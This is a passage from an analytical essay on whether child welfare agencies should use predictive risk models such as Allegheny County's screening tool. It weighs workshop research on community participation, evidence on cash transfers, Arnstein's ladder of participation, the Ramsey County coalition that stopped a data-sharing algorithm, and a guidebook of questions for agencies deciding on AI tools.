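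The researchers refined this by giving more weight to the cities and years that best matched Flint's earlier trend, and estimated a reduction of 7.0 points, or 32 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 12.9 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Flint's rate had already been falling by about a point a year, but it fell by more than five points in 2024. The team estimates that 57 fewer infants went through an investigation that year.

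It's less clear that fewer infants suffered maltreatment. Substantiated allegations fell by an estimated 1.3 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 1.6, so they may have stayed the same or gone up. The researchers have only one year of results after the launch, and they had no randomly chosen comparison group because every mother in Flint was eligible. One of the researchers, Mona Hanna, directs Rx Kids.

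Alaska, which pays its residents an annual dividend, provides similar evidence. In *Effects of Universal and Unconditional Cash Transfers on Child Abuse and Neglect*, Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023) used year-to-year differences in what families received. An extra $1,000 in the first few months of a child's life reduced the chance of a report to the agency by age three by 2 percentage points, or 10 percent. Flint families had received $4,500 by the time a baby was six months old, so the reduction there was about 7 percent per $1,000. The effects are similar in size, though the two studies measure different outcomes at different ages.

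The evidence from randomized trials on how cash might help is more mixed. In *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers*, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) assigned 1,000 low-income mothers of newborns to receive either $333 or $20 a month. The larger payment did not significantly reduce the hardship mothers reported and, if anything, slightly increased their psychological distress. These results don't fit well with the Flint researchers' view that cash works partly by relieving hardship and stress, although Flint's payments were larger. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (2025), Krause and colleagues found that parents in a trial of $1,000 a month for three years reported supervising their children more closely.

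Researchers have not published results on maltreatment from either trial, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Increasing Families' Incomes Helps Meet Children's Needs and Reduces Child Welfare Involvement*. A trial in Illinois should provide a more direct test. According to the William T. Grant Foundation, half of the trial's families will receive monthly cash for a year while the rest receive the usual services, and researchers will then compare child welfare outcomes. *EmPwR Study*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent, described the Illinois study as the largest US randomized trial of cash and child maltreatment.

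The cash support participants wanted is a good idea, but dropping a predictive model would free up only a small part of the money for a program like Flint's. Allegheny County paid the AFST's developers over $1 million, enough to give about 133 families the full $7,500. Flint had 1,065 births in 2024, so paying every family there would cost roughly $8 million a year.

### Abolishing the agency or the model

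Some participants wanted to abolish the child welfare system and start again. In one workshop, all four participants worked in the system and agreed that this would be the best solution. Several impacted parents who were very critical of the agencies disagreed and wanted a much smaller, reformed system instead.

Participants' views on the models did not follow from their views on the agencies. One parent wanted to reform the agencies but abolish the models. Two of the four workers who favored abolishing the agencies, a field director and a project manager, still saw a use for the models. One of them said "there's a place for the tools." Without agencies to investigate families, the tools would need a different purpose, such as helping to decide who gets housing or child care first.

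## Participation that can end in rejecting a tool

Participants could disagree so widely about the models because the researchers had asked whether agencies should use them at all. Projects that invite the public to help with government AI rarely raise that question. Some consult people on details, such as which records a model should use. Others practice participatory design, in which the people who will use or live with a technology help design it. Scandinavian researchers developed this method around the 1970s to give workers more power over the technology they used at work. People can do a lot of this work without having a say in whether the tool should exist.

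### Power and scope

Researchers often judge participation by the eight-rung ladder in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks how much power citizens have over public programs. On the bottom rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials try to win people over or correct their beliefs. Informing and consultation let people hear and be heard. Placation lets them advise while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain real power at partnership, where they negotiate with officials. They gain more at delegated power, where they hold most of the decision-making seats, and the top rung is citizen control. Arnstein called consultation on its own "still a sham," because it doesn't ensure that officials will take people's views into account.

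The ladder ranks how much power people have, but it also matters what they have power over. In *Yea or Nay* (2025), Liu and Xiao describe a project to build machine translation for African languages. Participants had complete control, which puts the project on the top rung, but it began from the premise that they would build the systems. Liu and Xiao also cite a review of 21 papers on participatory AI, most of which only informed or consulted people.

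Participants in the child welfare workshops could discuss anything, but no agency had agreed to act on what they said. Stapleton and colleagues place their study higher on Arnstein's ladder than earlier child welfare research in terms of scope, but concede that it may have shifted less power to communities. The ladder ranks participation by power, so it is hard to place the workshops above consultation.

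Zhu and colleagues compare their study most closely with *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), by Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, which involved 83 people, including families, agency employees and service providers. Brown's team worked with a child welfare agency that was developing a model, and asked participants about scenarios tied to particular design choices. The researchers found that participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions largely because they distrusted the existing system, and recommended greater transparency and better communication.

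Zhu and colleagues heard similar distrust but concluded that agencies should not use the models. They object to researchers treating discomfort as something to reduce, since a parent may have good reasons to be uncomfortable with a tool. But Chouldechova co-wrote both papers, the earlier one with Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, who developed the AFST.

In slides from a talk on the earlier workshops, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, Chouldechova (2020) reports that participants approved of offering young mothers home visits. But they thought that telling a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child would be a threat, and they were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool. A team asking how to communicate about the tool might respond by keeping it and not mentioning it, which would not be very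 transparent, while a team that could drop the tool would have to ask whether home visits needed it at all.

### The modest argument

Zhu and colleagues do not set out their case for asking the wider question step by step, but it comes to something like this:

1. People whom a government can investigate with the help of a tool have a claim to judge that tool, because the government is accountable to them.
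2. Officials who ask these people only how to design the tool have already assumed that the agency will use it.
3. So participation must also allow people to reject the tool.

The first premise is a view about democracy that no workshop could prove, but the workshops show that the people affected know things a designer might miss, such as a caseworker's fear of blame for overruling a high score. The second premise is close to true by definition. People can still object without being asked to, but researchers looking for design advice may record the objection as a problem with the design.

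The conclusion is ambiguous because "reject" could mean that people are free to say no, that the agency must answer them publicly, or that their refusal binds the agency. The argument supports the freedom to say no and probably the duty to answer. Justifying a binding veto would require another premise about who may decide on behalf of everyone else, including children named in future reports.

### The stronger argument

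To argue that agencies should not use the models at all, the authors borrow a test from Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), who wanted designers to consider when to leave something unbuilt. Baumer and Silberman wrote mostly about environmental technology. One of their examples is a set of temperature sensors that would tell gardeners where to plant tomatoes, which an experienced neighbor could do just as well. With the test filled in for child welfare, the argument runs:

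1. Agencies should not use a technology that does more harm than good and that an equally viable simpler approach could replace.
2. Predictive risk models do more harm than good in child welfare.
3. Better working conditions, changes to the law, money for families and community control of the agencies are equally viable.
4. So agencies should not use the models at all.

The first premise is reasonable, though stricter than what Baumer and Silberman proposed. They offered questions for designers to discuss and wrote that theirs was "not an argument against technology in general."

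Many workshop participants believed that the models do more harm than good, but the workshops can't establish that this second premise is true. Baumer and Silberman compare a technology's harm with the harm of the situation it addresses. In Allegheny, that means comparing the AFST with a hotline whose staff had no time to read all the records. The later finding that the racial gap in investigations narrowed counts against the premise there, although nobody knows whether the investigations protected children. The premise may well be true of worse tools, such as the commercial ones that Illinois and Los Angeles County dropped.

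The third premise depends on what the alternatives are supposed to replace. Cash might reduce the number of reports, but a screener would still have to decide how to handle those that came in. Smaller caseloads are a closer substitute, but someone would need to test them against a model to find out whether they work as well. An agency could also use an alternative and a model together, so a good alternative doesn't by itself rule out the model.

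The conclusion is also broader than what participants wanted, because several of them would have accepted prediction for deciding who gets help first.

Baumer and Silberman also ask whether a technology solves the real problem or only a version of it that suits a computer, a question the authors leave out of their argument. They give the example of 18th-century foresters who calculated the largest sustainable timber harvest but left out the role of birds, fungi and rotting wood, and ended up with diseased forests. This question fits child welfare better than the other two, because the AFST predicts removals as a stand-in for harm. An attorney in the workshops said the models "could just as easily be measuring the extent of racism." Someone making this argument would not have to show that the models do more harm than good, but would still have to account for the hospital records, which suggest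 that the scores reflect some real danger.

### Who gets to say no

The 35 people who chose to come to a workshop can't decide for everyone, so the workshops can't be treated as a vote. Arnstein also recognized how hard it is to organize a citizens' group that is representative and accountable. But the modest argument requires only a fair way for the public to decide, and the authors suggest one. Under laws known as Community Control Over Police Surveillance, elected representatives must approve a surveillance technology before an agency can use it. At least 20 jurisdictions had passed such laws by 2021, according to Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*.

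A more serious objection is that the children at risk were absent from the workshops. Parents have an obvious interest in avoiding an investigation, even when they are hurting a child who may need one. The best reply is that children also suffer when an agency removes them needlessly, and that agencies don't usually ask children about their tools either. One administrator in the workshops thought families, and "particularly even youth," were experts on their own lives. Former foster youth could speak to part of this, but nobody can ask a child in danger at home to attend a workshop, so for those children evidence about injuries and deaths has to count for more than anyone's opinion.

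Parents, workers and children might disagree even if all of them took part, as some parents and workers did over abolishing the agencies. The agency's power to take children is an argument for giving parents more say. It is a good reason to hear them first, but it doesn't settle what to do when a parent's interests conflict with a child's.

The authors raise the last difficulty themselves. Because they worked independently, they could ask any question, but agencies "have no reason to listen to our suggestions." Researchers who work with an agency have more influence but can ask fewer questions. The authors argue that independent researchers should work with groups of workers and residents who can pressure agencies.

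### Ramsey County

Residents of Ramsey County, Minnesota, showed that such pressure can work. In 2018 the county, the city of St. Paul and its public schools agreed to share data about children. The plan would use risk scores to flag children likely to become involved with the juvenile justice system, according to an organizer's account, *When Data Is Misused*, in Minnesota Women's Press. An outside organization, the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, would look for the factors that predicted success at school or trouble with the law.

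One opponent, Laura LaBlanc, tried to get the St. Paul school board to delay its decision. The Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling* reported that the board approved the plan unanimously, as did the city council, the county board and the leaders of another school district.

The opponents then formed the Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm. *Activist speaks about success in fighting algorithm* (Daily Mining Gazette, 2019) describes how they consulted experts in data science and juvenile justice, and how parents explained the agreement in "Tek Talks" that they shared on social media. Crystal Norcross, an American Indian parent whose family had been through the system, told the Star Tribune that children like hers "are usually the ones to slide through the cracks." The county attorney, John Choi, said he was open to helping young people without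 predictive analytics if there was a better way.

In January 2019 the agencies announced that they would dissolve the agreement. Stapleton and colleagues credit parents and teachers with blocking the algorithm. The Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm (2019) counted more than 20 organizations and 35 other residents among its members, and asked for a formal role in whatever the agencies did next.

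The Ramsey County case shows that people can reject a tool without being invited to help design it. It also weakens the case for relying on elected representatives, who had approved this plan with no votes against it. A law requiring their approval would help only if residents heard about a plan early enough to influence the vote. The opponents were self-selected, much like the workshop participants, and their success doesn't show that they were right. The agencies never carried out the plan, so nobody can say whether it would have harmed or helped children. It was probably also easier to stop because no one depended on it yet.

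St. Paul has since moved to give up a technology it was already using, announcing in August 2026 that it would remove its two Flock license plate cameras because residents worried about other jurisdictions getting the data, according to MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026). But Combs (2026), in *Overview*, reports that activists and council members have warned about cameras the county operates, so residents may still have to deal with another public body's version of a tool the city has rejected.

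### The decision inside agencies

Zhu and other researchers later studied the people who can approve or stop a tool. For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, including Zhu, contacted 19 public agencies and interviewed 16 people at the three that agreed to take part. Six were agency leaders, six worked in research and development, and four were frontline workers or their managers. In 90-minute sessions, the participants described past decisions about AI and then suggested what future decisions should take into account.

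One agency built a model to help screen reports of child maltreatment but never used it, because a director objected. The director belonged to a minority group, had been a teenage parent and had once come to the attention of child services, and wondered how the model would have affected their family at the time. A manager thought the director was mistaken, since the model would probably have rated the family as very low risk. The director had personal experience of the system, but could stop the tool only because of their position at the agency.

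Ordinary staff had much less influence. Leaders and developers often attributed frontline workers' objections to ignorance of AI or fear of losing their jobs, and tried to "convince" them, which resembles the therapy rung of Arnstein's ladder. The workers' concerns were more specific. One pointed out that a tool is only as good as the data workers enter, and that managers who say it only takes "a button" don't understand the work. Workers wanted a say in what a model should predict, but agencies usually brought them in late, to try out a tool that was already built.

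Families had even less influence. Most participants had little or no contact with the communities their tools affected, though one agency got advice from an outside committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Several participants wanted to involve the public but didn't know whom to approach or how to pay them. One said that letting a community shape a predictive model "still feels a little foreign."

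Agencies can't always deliberately accept or reject a tool, because they may not know they have it. Participants at one agency said that companies added AI to software the city already used without telling anyone. These three agencies may also be better than most, because the researchers suspected that they were relatively advanced in thinking about responsible AI.

### The Situate AI Guidebook

The same researchers also developed a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a tool, described in *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024). Over eight months they worked with 32 people from four public agencies and three community advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers or analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Each participant suggested questions an agency should discuss before building or adopting an AI tool, then commented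 on questions from earlier sessions. *Studying Up Public Sector AI* uses some of the same interviews, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The result is a list of 132 questions, of which 52 concern the tool's goals and use, 38 its social and legal effects, 18 its data and model, and 24 how the agency would run it. One question is what evidence there is that the problem exists, and another is what evidence suggests technology could remedy it. For a third, staff imagine that the tool works perfectly and consider what problems it would cause elsewhere. With the AFST, they might imagine that it predicted every removal correctly and then ask whether the removals were justified.

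The process has four stages. A facilitator chooses topics and invites people to a workshop. The group picks its questions and discusses them. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the main arguments against it and any remaining work. Finally, the agency publishes the report and invites comments at public meetings and online. The researchers originally required everyone to agree on a recommendation, but they dropped the requirement after participants told them it was impractical.

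This gives staff a chance to stop a bad idea before the agency has spent much on it. One developer's team had tried to talk its leaders out of a fraud-detection model because it would have wrongly flagged too many people. A discussion like the one in the guidebook would have given the team a formal place to make that case, but not a veto. An agency that had already made up its mind could work through the questions and go ahead anyway.

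Families and other members of the public are guaranteed a chance to take part only after agency staff have written their recommendation, which counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation. The guidebook says that discussions of a tool's goals would benefit from having community members present, but the researchers designed this version for agency staff and say it doesn't directly support conversations with outsiders. One community advocate complained that agencies bring people in and then don't follow up. The advocates wanted to attend the workshops, and a later version could include them.

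The four agencies planned to try the guidebook in pilots, but the paper has no results from actual use, so it can't show whether the questions lead agencies to reject tools they would otherwise have built. More generally, Saxena and colleagues, who support participatory design, wrote in 2025 that there was limited evidence that it leads to responsible AI. They proposed writing participation into agencies' contracts with AI companies, which might help agencies that buy tools rather than build them.

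Liu and Xiao want the public and officials to compare an AI project with other solutions, including doing nothing. People would agree on what counts as success before looking at the options, so that nobody could choose the criteria to suit a favorite project. This would have helped with the stronger argument against predictive risk models, in which the alternatives are called equally viable with no prior agreement on what they have to achieve. But Liu and Xiao have only proposed the process, and they admit that it may not work where officials don't want to involve the public.

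Zhu has said less individually than these joint papers might suggest. Zhu's personal website describes research on how people respond to AI, including "use, non-use, and broader social practices." It lists work on designing AI applications and a paper about queer artists who refuse to use generative AI. Zhu doesn't argue there that agencies should reject predictive models, but made that claim with seven co-authors in the 2022 paper. In the guidebook, Zhu and a different group of co-authors ask "whether and under what conditions" an agency should proceed, and they see great potential for AI to improve public services as well as to do harm. They treat rejecting the tool as one possible result of the discussion and building it as another.
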